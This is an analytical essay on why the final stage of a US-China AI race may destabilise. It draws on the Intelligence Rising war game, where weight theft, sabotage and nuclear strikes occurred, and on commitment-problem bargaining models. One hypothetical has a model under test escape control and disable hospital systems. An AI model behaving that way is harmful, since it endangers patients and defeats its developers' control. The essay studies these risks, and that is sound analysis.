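# Why the last stage of an AI race is unstable: cyber attacks, military imbalance and accumulated tension

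## What the endgame of an AI race is, and what it means for it to destabilise

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to be first to build artificial intelligence much more capable than any that exists. The states in the present race are the United States and China. The leading American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete with a growing group of developers that includes older internet firms such as Tencent and Baidu. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and judges that only money and physical limits hold either of them back. The two races can merge when a state and the companies aligned with it act together as a bloc. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*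 (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that blocs usually formed along national lines in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game whose players act as governments and AI companies.

The leader in a race is the side closest to the decisive technology, and the runner-up is the next closest. American companies hold the lead, though estimates of its length differ. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the top of the capability index that the research group Epoch AI maintained in October 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are Chinese, and the top one scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months before. Also in October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. These estimates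 are closer than they look, because a few points on a test can represent half a year of work. China Daily is also state-run and has a reason to prefer the number that sounds smaller. By either estimate the lead is short, so the leader has little room to slow down and the runner-up has the skill to use anything it steals.

### What the two sides are racing for

Most policy papers call the goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, require it to match humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and note that some researchers avoid the term. Gruetzemacher and colleagues define the goal by its effects. The final technology in their game is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did,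 and more than electricity did. AI could meet a definition based on ability before it meets one based on effects. A country might own a system that matches people at most work years before its economy or army changed noticeably, and a rival would still have time to act during those years.

First place seems worth a great deal of risk because it could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic, a leading AI company, explains why it wants the United States well in front. It argues that a government can put a new capability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, into military service within weeks. A lead in AI also tends to grow, because better models speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials and help to build their own successors. Anthropic thinks that tighter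 export controls on chips, and action against Chinese firms that copy the abilities of American models, might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. As an example of what a Chinese lead could mean, it cites its own Mythos Preview, a model that finds and combines software vulnerabilities without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure. Chinese officials might already fear that the American government will use such a model against Chinese infrastructure.

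Others doubt that winning would bring such a large advantage. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not bring automatic dominance. Its owner would have to turn it into wealth and power more efficiently than by other means, and might fail. In RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

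However, the stability of the endgame may depend more on what governments believe than on which of these writers is right. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to act early, even if the advantage would never have materialised, while a government that doesn't expect this may not act. Stokes places China between the two, writing that AGI is becoming a higher priority for its government but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

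### Where the endgame begins

The endgame is the last stage of a race, when people believe that at least one side is close to the decisive technology. Stokes divides the approach to AGI and its aftermath into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one state is on the verge of achieving it, only one state has it, and both have it.

On this scheme, the endgame begins when one state reaches the cusp and continues after that state has AGI, for as long as its rival can still steal the technology, wreck it or catch up before the owner has converted it into power. Stokes's advice to the American government covers both stages. He wants officials to use a scenario exercise to rehearse when Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI, with military strikes on data centres among the options to consider, as Wilkins reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military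 Strikes* (2026). He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. The scheme has no phase for both states being on the cusp together, which is an awkward omission because Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw more than one team reach the final technology in the same last turn.

Whether anyone is on the cusp now is unsettled, and opinion has moved quickly. In December 2025 Negele and colleagues gave 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier, as a plausible window for AGI. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world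 without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only a 50 per cent chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

The biggest reason for the change was a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, which agrees with the figure Lifland and colleagues use, that progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. That puts events five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues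 (2025). Even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 below 4 per cent.

All this rests heavily on one company and one investigation. METR's 95 per cent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions widen the range of estimates to between 1.1 and 2.9. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the large Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gave Chinese readers these details within two days of the forecast, so the runner-up can follow estimates of the leader's progress almost as soon as they appear.

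A rival can follow only part of the leader's progress, though. Stokes warns that his phases might blur together if the emergence of AGI is neither discrete nor observable. If AGI emerges gradually, no single day separates a state that is close to having it from one that has it, and two governments may reasonably disagree about which they are looking at. If its emergence can't be observed, the decisive steps happen inside a company, where rivals can't see them. METR needed eleven weeks, internal data and interviews with staff to make its estimate. It also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute, the computing power used to build models, could not explain the acceleration, but it removed the specific evidence for this from the public version, as 凤凰网 noted. A foreign intelligence service reading that version would learn that the leader had sped up, but not exactly why. In the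 RAND collection, Sarah Kreps locates the danger in this kind of long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. During such a period, one side may believe that the endgame has begun while the other thinks it is years away.

### What counts as destabilisation

An endgame destabilises when there is an abrupt change in who leads, who is allied with whom, or whether anyone is using force. A runner-up catching up over several years by hiring researchers and building data centres does not count, because that change is gradual. A destabilising change does not have to be for the worse.

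Suppose that the leader is a year ahead and the runner-up's hackers copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The theft counts as destabilising because a side that led alone now has an equal, without any fighting or change in alliances. This is true even if the thief owns fewer chips and can run fewer copies. The runner-up has used cyber power, the ability to break into, steal from or damage computer systems, and to defend one's own. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the weights too.

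Now suppose that the hackers fail. The runner-up mobilises troops and demands that the leader halt its project, and within a fortnight the two governments are negotiating. This endgame has also destabilised, because the runner-up has turned to hard power, which means military force and the credible threat of it. Mobilising troops to coerce the leader counts even if they never leave their assembly areas and even if talks follow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list negotiation alongside escalation among the results of sudden late shifts in their game, and report that sometimes no team reacts at all. An endgame can therefore be unstable without leading to war.

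Suppose instead that a model under test at the leader's laboratory accidentally gets out of control and disables hospital computers across the leader's own country. The runner-up neither caused the failure nor takes advantage of it. People may die, and the laboratory may face a public inquiry, but this does not count as destabilisation because the order of the race, the alliances and the use of force stay as they were. The accident could lead to destabilisation if the leader's government mistook it for a foreign attack and retaliated, but the retaliation would then be the abrupt change.

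### Preventive and pre-emptive attacks

Rivals have most reason to consider an attack when the leader in the race pursues the decisive technology unilaterally, meaning without their agreement. Both the American and Chinese efforts are currently unilateral. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, but neither country has consented to the other's pursuit of the technology.

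A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, but the Israeli government was concerned that the reactor might one day allow it to build one. A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's air assault on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, although historians still argue over whether Egypt intended to attack.

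Sabotaging a data centre in the middle of a training run would normally be preventive rather than preemptive, since an unfinished model is not yet a threat. Writers on AI do not always make this distinction. Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. Its proposers call that sabotage preventive, while *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a commentary on the idea, calls it "preemptive action". The distinction affects what an attacker has to justify. A government that expects missiles within hours can argue that it had no time to talk, but one that fears a stronger rival next year does have time, so it has to explain why it would fight rather than bargain. One answer is the commitment problem: the side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength.

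### Three claims about late crises

After 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that destabilisation in the endgame is "unfortunately common". They attribute it to several sources, including cyber attacks, disparities in military strength and tensions built up during the race. They also consider it foreseeable, adding in a footnote that the late use of cyber power, like other events that abruptly shift the game, can reasonably be anticipated as a response to the unilateral pursuit of radically transformative AI. Miles Brundage, writing in the RAND collection, likewise argues that racing invites violent conflict.

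The claims need separate tests. Crises might be common in a game because players know the last turn is coming and have no reason to save their resources. That would reveal little about how governments behave when they don't know when the race will end. Rivals might predictably attack a state that raced alone, yet late crises could still be rare because few states dared to race alone. And even if there are several sources of instability, one of them might do nearly all the damage. If that source is the theft of model weights, better computer security could remove much of the danger. If it is the leader's refusal to seek agreement, better security alone could leave the runner-up with no option but force.

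## What 43 runs of the Intelligence Rising game showed

These claims come from people who have watched players reach the end of an AI race dozens of times. Their game, Intelligence Rising, grew out of a three-person role-play that Shahar Avin joined in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Avin works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's description of the game, that first attempt "did not end well". For the next two years the game had hardly any rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 people. At most of them, the players did whatever they thought their characters would do and the facilitator decided what followed, so the results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. In 2019 the designers added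 fixed teams and a system for research, and in 2020 they moved the game online.

The structured game has four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese. Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. The teams first negotiate, then each chooses two policy actions and assigns its AI talent to research. A policy action can be anything the players think of, such as a visa programme or a naval blockade. AI talent represents researchers, data and computing power. The teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices at once. Each team may keep its research and one policy action secret.

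Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries make others possible. The tree has four levels and two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth level leads to radically transformative AI, either as AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, or as Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of narrower systems that together can do the same work.

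Each team also has scores for soft power (persuasion and lawmaking), hard power, cyber power and budget, which players use to carry out their policy actions. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to see whether an action works, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. All teams share one more score, global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slide deck that introduces new players to the rules, gives two ways to win. A team can raise one of its powers three points above the next highest and keep it there for a full turn, or it can safely develop either form of the final technology. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or somebody develops the final technology without enough safety measures. Several teams can win by building safe systems, but persuading the others to stop does not count as a win.

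### A final turn in which a theft succeeds

The turn below, the last of six, is invented, but facilitators have seen all its moves in real games. Alphabet is one research project away from AGI, China leads in cyber power, and global stability has fallen to 3. During the negotiations China proposes a treaty, but the half-hour runs out before the players agree on its terms.

Alphabet now puts all its talent into AGI. The American government uses an action to add its cyber power to Alphabet's defences. China uses its secret action to break into Alphabet's systems, and Tencent keeps its talent ready to deploy whatever China steals.

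The facilitator resolves the break-in first. The slides do not specify how to resolve a contested hack, so the odds given here are based on an assumed rule in which each side rolls one die per point of cyber power and the attacker needs more 5s and 6s than the defender. With six points against Alphabet's four, China would succeed about 54 per cent of the time. American help raises the defence to six points, but China would still succeed about 38 per cent of the time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that thefts could succeed even after companies and states had pooled their cyber power, because the result depended on the dice.

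China's roll succeeds, and so does Alphabet's own project. There are now two AGIs where most players had expected one, and the American team has no turn left to respond. The facilitator asks each bloc whether it wants to delay deployment. Both decline, and each rolls to find out whether its system is safe. Suppose Alphabet's safety research gives it an 80 per cent chance, while Tencent, which has less experience of making such a system safe, has a 60 per cent chance. If the rolls are independent, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent. One unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending for everyone, so the theft has lowered the chance of avoiding one from 80 per cent to 48 per cent, without any armed conflict and even though both sides wanted a safe system equally.

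### What the facilitators saw

The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated them, sometimes jointly. Written records exist for 17. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any games. He gave each facilitator the records of his own games as a reminder. The three then listed their observations separately and met to sort them into clusters. The journal *Futures* published the study in February 2025. This version gives the same account of the endgame as Gruetzemacher and colleagues' October 2024 preprint but leaves out the preprint's executive summary.

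The facilitators describe the frequency of late events in words:

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Someone steals model weights or research secrets | "one of the most common things" in all games |
| One bloc leads in cyber power and the other in research late in the game | "surprisingly common" |
| More than one team reaches the final technology on the last turn | "often" |
| The runner-up attacks to stop the leader | "in quite a few games" |
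| A state uses nuclear weapons | "in a few games" |
| A lead in cyber power ends the game before anyone has the final technology | "not frequent" |
| A team delays deployment because of imminent safety concerns | never |

Theft did the most damage when one bloc led in cyber power and the other in research, because the stronger hackers could then steal research more advanced than their own. Teams that had neglected security often learned only in the last turn or two that a rival had copied their work. A theft while the final turn was being resolved could suddenly change the whole race, as in the example above.

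Both blocs attacked when they were behind. The facilitators give the example of a joint hack by China and Tencent, who hope to halt Alphabet's project or be ready to take the technology if it works. "Attack" therefore includes cyber theft and sabotage, and the finding does not mean that the trailing bloc usually went to war.

Hard power seldom mattered much before the endgame, and when it did, the reason was usually Taiwan. In the endgame, states mobilised and deployed troops, fought with autonomous weapons and, in a few games, used nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved an ending. Teams lost data centres, AI talent and safety research, and any team that still had a working project had a strong reason to deploy it quickly. The facilitators nonetheless found that building up hard power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, because everyone could see an army grow,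 while teams could often develop cyber power in secret.

When players portrayed the leaders in Washington and Beijing more realistically, races often led to late negotiations. The negotiators had little time and usually failed to find terms that suited both states. When they did sign a hurried agreement, one party often broke it, and the game ended with cyber attacks, military force or both. In a few games, the players agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if the players had put effort into verification, but usually at least one team with a large research capacity still cheated.

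American elections were another threat to agreements. Dice decided an election every second turn, with some allowance for events in the game, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust between states badly. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher said that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables.

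Danger remained even when a late shock led to talks, or to no reaction beyond each bloc's roll for the safety of its system. The facilitators believe that using cyber power late in the game makes a bad outcome for the world more likely. This fits the worked example, in which a second system adds a second chance of disaster even if everyone stays calm.

The world was already unstable by the time these crises arrived. The facilitators give the example of a game in which the stability score falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by turn four, mainly because of unaddressed harms from new AI products and hostile actions between the United States and China. At that level, everyone loses after a few more failures.

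No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many players knew the safety arguments well, and those who ran companies spent much of the game explaining the importance of safety to governments, then cut corners at the end. Players did sometimes pause AI development before anyone had reached the final technology, and those games often went better. Pausing early is easier for the leader because nobody is yet within one roll of winning.

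### A game that ended in a nuclear strike

One remote game shows how these events can follow from each other. Its players belonged to the fifth edition of AI Safety Camp, a training programme for researchers. This was almost certainly the game that Gruetzemacher ran on 27 February 2021. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* dates a write-up of that edition to June 2021, and the list by Gruetzemacher and colleagues includes only one remote game before that month.

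The American team spent six years of game time securing an agreement under which the two governments would hold back their companies' work on more capable AI. China signed, but its player was secretly building up cyber power, having noticed that a three-point lead would win the game. When China came close to that lead, the Americans agreed to let Alphabet break the agreement by researching cyber weapons. Alphabet's player saw a chance to go further and researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. He wanted to do this secretly but did not understand the rules for secret actions, so everyone saw it.

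China attacked Alphabet's headquarters in California with conventional forces and its servers with cyber power. Alphabet had so little talent left that its attempt to build AGI failed. The American president retaliated with strategic nuclear weapons, but this did not stop China's cyber forces because they were too widely distributed. China gained a decisive strategic advantage, then spent years checking the safety of its own system before deploying it successfully.

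Those years of checking are hard to reconcile with the statement that no team ever delayed deployment over safety. The facilitators may have meant only teams that still faced competition, since China had no serious rival by then and had nothing to lose by waiting.

The game fits the claim that rivals will respond to a unilateral bid for the technology with attacks, since China struck as soon as it saw what Alphabet was doing. But the rules and the facilitator also contributed to the crisis. China had so much cyber power because the rules made a lead in it a way to win, and the Americans cheated because that lead was growing. China's player had considered only anonymous cyber attacks until the facilitator mentioned that other countries would condone military force. If the facilitator had said something different, the crisis might have stayed limited to cyber attacks.

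### How far to trust the findings

The facilitators' accounts are too vague to show how many games included attacks by the runner-up. The journal version of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study reports them "in quite a few games", and the preprint's executive summary says they happened often. Axios, summarising the same work, wrote that governments that see themselves as falling behind "sometimes" resort to military action. Ten games out of 43 might fit any of these descriptions, and so might twenty. After a game, the facilitators could fill in a form that asked how prominent each of eleven themes had been, including military threats and cyber operations. They did so for 17 games, and a simple tally of those forms would be more informative than these descriptions, but the study does not include one. For the other 26 games, the evidence is largely what the facilitators remember, helped in some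 cases by a report they had written for the client, and dramatic endings are easier to remember than dull ones.

A tally is not enough to show that attacks are a predictable response to unilateral pursuit. One would also need to know how many teams pursued the technology alone without being attacked, and how often conflict broke out when no team had done so. The study gives neither figure. Its account of broken agreements also complicates the claim, because late conflict followed some attempts at cooperation too. A team that cheats on an agreement could fairly be said to have gone back to unilateral pursuit, but counting it that way makes the claim harder to test, since almost any late conflict will then have a unilateral bid somewhere in its history.

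Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped to design the game, ran it, interpreted it and wrote up the results. They compared notes throughout, so their memories are not independent. They acknowledge all this and add that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. One of the game's two purposes is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which gives its designers some reason to prefer a game in which things go wrong. The design can also produce findings such as the fall in global stability, because the designers made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. When governments act late and stability falls, the game is working as intended, and the result adds little to what the designers already believed about real governments.

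The players were an unusual group. Of the 43 games, 34 took place in Europe or the United States, one in Singapore and eight online. All five conference games were held at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other clients included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups, and the study has no separate category for governments. Most players came from the United States and Europe, so China's attacks in these games largely reflected Western ideas of China. The facilitators noticed that players felt more comfortable in Western roles, and they doubt whether players who performed a role confidently also portrayed it accurately. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

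On the other hand, these players knew the subject. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Their concern about AI risk should also have made them more cautious than real executives. If people who take the danger seriously still refuse to delay deployment, those under commercial pressure seem unlikely to do better. This inference is weaker because the game offers no reward for waiting. A team that delays on the last turn gives up its remaining chance of victory, and a rival may deploy anyway.

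The win conditions probably also distort the evidence on power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that states often tried to accumulate soft, hard or cyber power because doing so could win the game. A team could win outright by staying three points ahead for two years. Real governments want power too, but they have no equivalent way to win. Under this rule, any build-up could lead to final victory, so the other teams had to treat it as an emergency even if the team building up had threatened nobody. Some of the disparities that the facilitators call destabilising may have been destabilising for this reason.

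The game has only four teams, so an attacker also has no allies to restrain it, and no neutral government can mediate. The authors reply that they tried other kinds of team in the early free-form games and found that teams with neither advanced AI nor the authority to govern it rarely changed the outcome. But that finding is about whole games, and a mediator might matter most in a crisis.

Some evidence suggests that role-play can predict behaviour in conflicts. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong, who asked people to forecast the decisions that parties to real conflicts had made. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to the actual decisions. However, the researchers could check these forecasts because the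 conflicts had already happened. Forecasts of an AI endgame can't be checked this way, and the
players' choices in this game depend on a technology whose effects the facilitator has to make up.

The game's designers made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts, partly for drama and partly so that players would still recognise the political world at the end. By 2024 they had concluded that the fast schedule was surprisingly accurate. This makes the technology tree more credible, but it isn't evidence about how leaders would behave, such as whether a president would bomb a data centre.

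The results that surprised the facilitators deserve more trust than those they had designed the game to produce. They had not expected one bloc to lead so often in cyber power while the other led in research. The rules gave teams no obvious reason to specialise this way, since a bloc could invest in both. If real blocs also tend to specialise, the state that is behind in research will often have both the most reason to steal the technology and the greatest ability to do it.

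### The last-turn effect

Players behave differently when they know that a game is about to end. A team that attacks in the middle of a game risks retaliation or lost cooperation in later turns, but on the last turn that risk is gone. Suppose that an attack gains a team 3 points at once and then loses it 1 point in every later turn. With five turns still to come, the team loses 2 points overall. With two to come it gains 1 point, and on the last turn it gains all 3. The same team therefore has more reason to attack as the game nears its end.

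If teams expect betrayal on the last turn, they also have less reason to cooperate on the turn before, because they can't trust any promise of cooperation they would get in return. Among perfectly rational players, this reasoning can undo cooperation all the way back to the first turn. Real players seldom look that far ahead, and their cooperation is more likely to break down near the end.

Intelligence Rising has the conditions for this effect. The slides tell players at the start that there will be four to six rounds. In the fourth round they can't be sure whether it is the last, but nobody expects a seventh, and knowing that a session lasts about four hours also helps them guess when the game will end. The effect could explain several of the late events. Agreements may collapse in the closing minutes because nobody can punish a cheat afterwards. Teams may use the hard power they have saved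 all game because it will be worth nothing when the game stops. They might also be more willing to use nuclear weapons because no player has to govern the country that the retaliation destroys.

The approaching end of the game does not explain all of the aggression. Theft and sabotage began early in most games, when players still had many turns left. In the February 2021 game, China attacked because Alphabet had taken a visible step towards AGI, and a similar step a few turns earlier might have brought the same response. Somebody is also usually about to obtain the final technology on the last turn, so players who attack then could be reacting to the end of the game, the technology or both. Records showing only that attacks came late are not enough to tell which.

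The distinction matters because real governments have no final round. An attacking state's government and population have to live with the consequences. A similar effect could still arise if leaders believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They might think that they would soon lose their ability to retaliate, bargain or punish, in which case future consequences would restrain them as little as they restrain a player on turn six. If James Fearon is right that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other after AGI, that belief would be mistaken, and a government that understood this would have more reason to hold back.

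A small rule change would help show which explanation is better. Instead of announcing four to six rounds, the facilitator could roll a die after each turn and end the game on a 1. Players could then always expect five more turns on average, so the attack in the example above would lose 2 points on average no matter when a team made it. If runners-up still attacked whenever a rival came close to the final technology, the reason could not be that they knew the game was about to end.

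## Why a rival might attack before the leader succeeds

Players in a four-hour game may attack because they know it is about to end. Governments have no fixed end to plan around, so a real runner-up would need a different reason to attack. The leading candidate is the commitment problem, which political scientists described long before the current AI race.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value. If two governments could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could divide the disputed land or wealth accordingly without fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. It gave two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to exaggerate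 both. The second is that even when the two sides can find acceptable terms, one of them cannot trust the other to keep to those terms later.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to a race for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, and gives more weight to the problem of trust. Better information about the leader would not solve that problem, because a runner-up might know the leader's exact strength and still have no reason to believe its promises.

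*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why promises meant to prevent war can fail when power is shifting. A state that expects to weaken can threaten to fight while it is still strong. To buy it off, the rising state must promise it a good share of future benefits. Once the rising state has grown strong, it may want to take that share back, and if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, it "is certain to want to renege". The declining state foresees this, so it fights before it weakens. In an AI race, the leader is the rising state and the runner-up is the declining one, even if the runner-up's army is just as strong today.

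### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If they fought a war, the winner would take the entire prize every year from then on. Fighting would also leave the runner-up worse off by the equivalent of 0.1 in each of those years.

If the runner-up goes to war today, it has a 0.5 chance of winning, so war is worth an average of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year to it, or 4 in total. Next year the leader will have AGI, and the runner-up's chance of winning will fall to 0.1. War would then be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the runner-up, so the leader would have no need to offer it anything. The most the leader can credibly offer is therefore the whole of this year's prize, worth 1, while the runner-up is still strong enough to insist on it. The runner-up attacks because war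 is worth more to it than the most it could get from peace.

If war would do both sides equal damage, each can expect 4 from fighting today, while a permanent equal split would give each of them 5. But once the leader has AGI, it would win a war with a probability of 0.9. War would then be worth (0.9 − 0.1) × 10 = 8 to the leader, so it would no longer settle for 5. Even if the leader's government sincerely wants an equal split today, it cannot commit itself or its successors to accepting one later.

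A much smaller shift would be enough to cause war. If the runner-up's later chance of winning is *q*, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 10 × (*q* − 0.1). This falls below 4 once *q* drops below about 0.43, which is only 0.07 below today's 0.5. The margin is narrow because the leader has only one year's prize to compensate the runner-up for a permanent loss.

The speed of a shift in power therefore matters as much as its size. If the runner-up's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in six equal yearly steps, the leader could compensate it for each step, and the runner-up would not do better by fighting in any year. The total loss of power is the same as in a single drop, but the two sides stay at peace because the runner-up never has to accept a large loss in return for a promise.

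### When an attack only delays the leader

Wrecking an AI project's data centre or corrupting a training run would rarely stop the leader permanently, but might delay it by months or a few years. Suppose the two states split the prize equally while their power is balanced. The runner-up then receives 0.5 a year until the leader has AGI, and nothing afterwards. An attack would postpone the leader's AGI, but the runner-up would lose 1 from retaliation and reduced trade, the same as the total losses from the war above. To prevent the attack, the leader can offer its own half of this year's prize, worth 0.5.

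| Delay | What the runner-up keeps | Gain after the cost of attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.45 | −0.55 | No reason to attack |
| 2 years | 0.86 | −0.15 | No reason to attack |
| 3 years | 1.22 | 0.22 | The leader can buy peace |
| 4 years | 1.55 | 0.55 | The leader cannot offer enough |

Stopping the leader for ever would be worth 4.5 before subtracting what the rival gives up by attacking, and a three-year delay brings only about a quarter of that benefit. This makes open attack much less attractive, but covert sabotage may require the rival to give up very little. If it gives up 0.2 instead of 1, a two-year delay gains it 0.66, which is more than the leader can offer. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection on the AGI race, notes that defences discourage an attacker only if attacking is not cheap, and that some ways of attacking AI would need very small investments. Someone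 with almost nothing to lose has reason to try even an attack that will probably fail.

These calculations leave out what each side does during the delay. The leader will repair the damage, protect itself better and perhaps treat the runner-up more harshly when it succeeds. The runner-up may catch up. If it is six months behind, a one-year delay could put it in front, and the delay would then be worth far more than 0.45. Sabotage is therefore most tempting in a close race, though a successful saboteur would take over the leader's position and its problems, including a rival with strong reason to strike back.

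### From a bid for AGI to an attack

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call late attacks a foreseeable response to unilateral pursuit. The commitment problem supplies the core of an argument for this, but the full argument needs five premises:

1. The runner-up learns of the leader's bid.
2. It believes that the leader's success would leave it at the leader's mercy.
3. It cannot trust the leader's promises of restraint.
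4. It has a means of attack that might work.
5. It judges waiting to be worse than attacking.

A rational government for which all five were true would attack. Each of them is open to a serious objection.

A runner-up would probably learn that a bid was under way. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to watch American projects closely and doubts that American laboratories are secure enough to stop it. It is harder to know how close the leader is to success, so the runner-up might notice too late to act. But uncertainty can also make a government act too soon. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* predicts mutual surveillance "verging on paranoia", in which either side might mistake an ordinary training run for the decisive one. Poor information makes a well-timed attack less likely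 and a mistaken one more likely, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Whether AGI would put a nuclear power at its rival's mercy

James Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, disputes the idea that the runner-up would be helpless. In his 2025 essay for the RAND collection, he argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a rival able to destroy some of its cities. To do so safely, it would need either a first strike that completely disarmed the rival or a nearly perfect defence.

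A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Fearon points out that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right and that nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. If each of 1,000 independent steps had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, they would all work only 37 per cent of the time. Real plans include back-ups, so this calculation overstates the difficulty. But even an AGI could not reliably calculate the odds of an operation that nobody had ever tried, and the rival could add decoys to lower the chance of success.

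Perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a state can deliver a bomb by other means. Traffickers move large quantities of drugs across guarded borders, and Fearon sees no reason why a frightened state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it feared American defences.

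Fearon compares conflict before the invention of nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can beat the stronger one. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either.

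In the worked example, Fearon's argument implies that the runner-up's position would not fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If the runner-up's nuclear weapons kept its position above 0.43, the leader could always find an offer that was better than war. The leader's nuclear weapons would also make attacking now more damaging to the runner-up. If the runner-up lost 0.5 a year from war instead of 0.1, a war today would be worth nothing to it, and even a poor peace would be at least as good.

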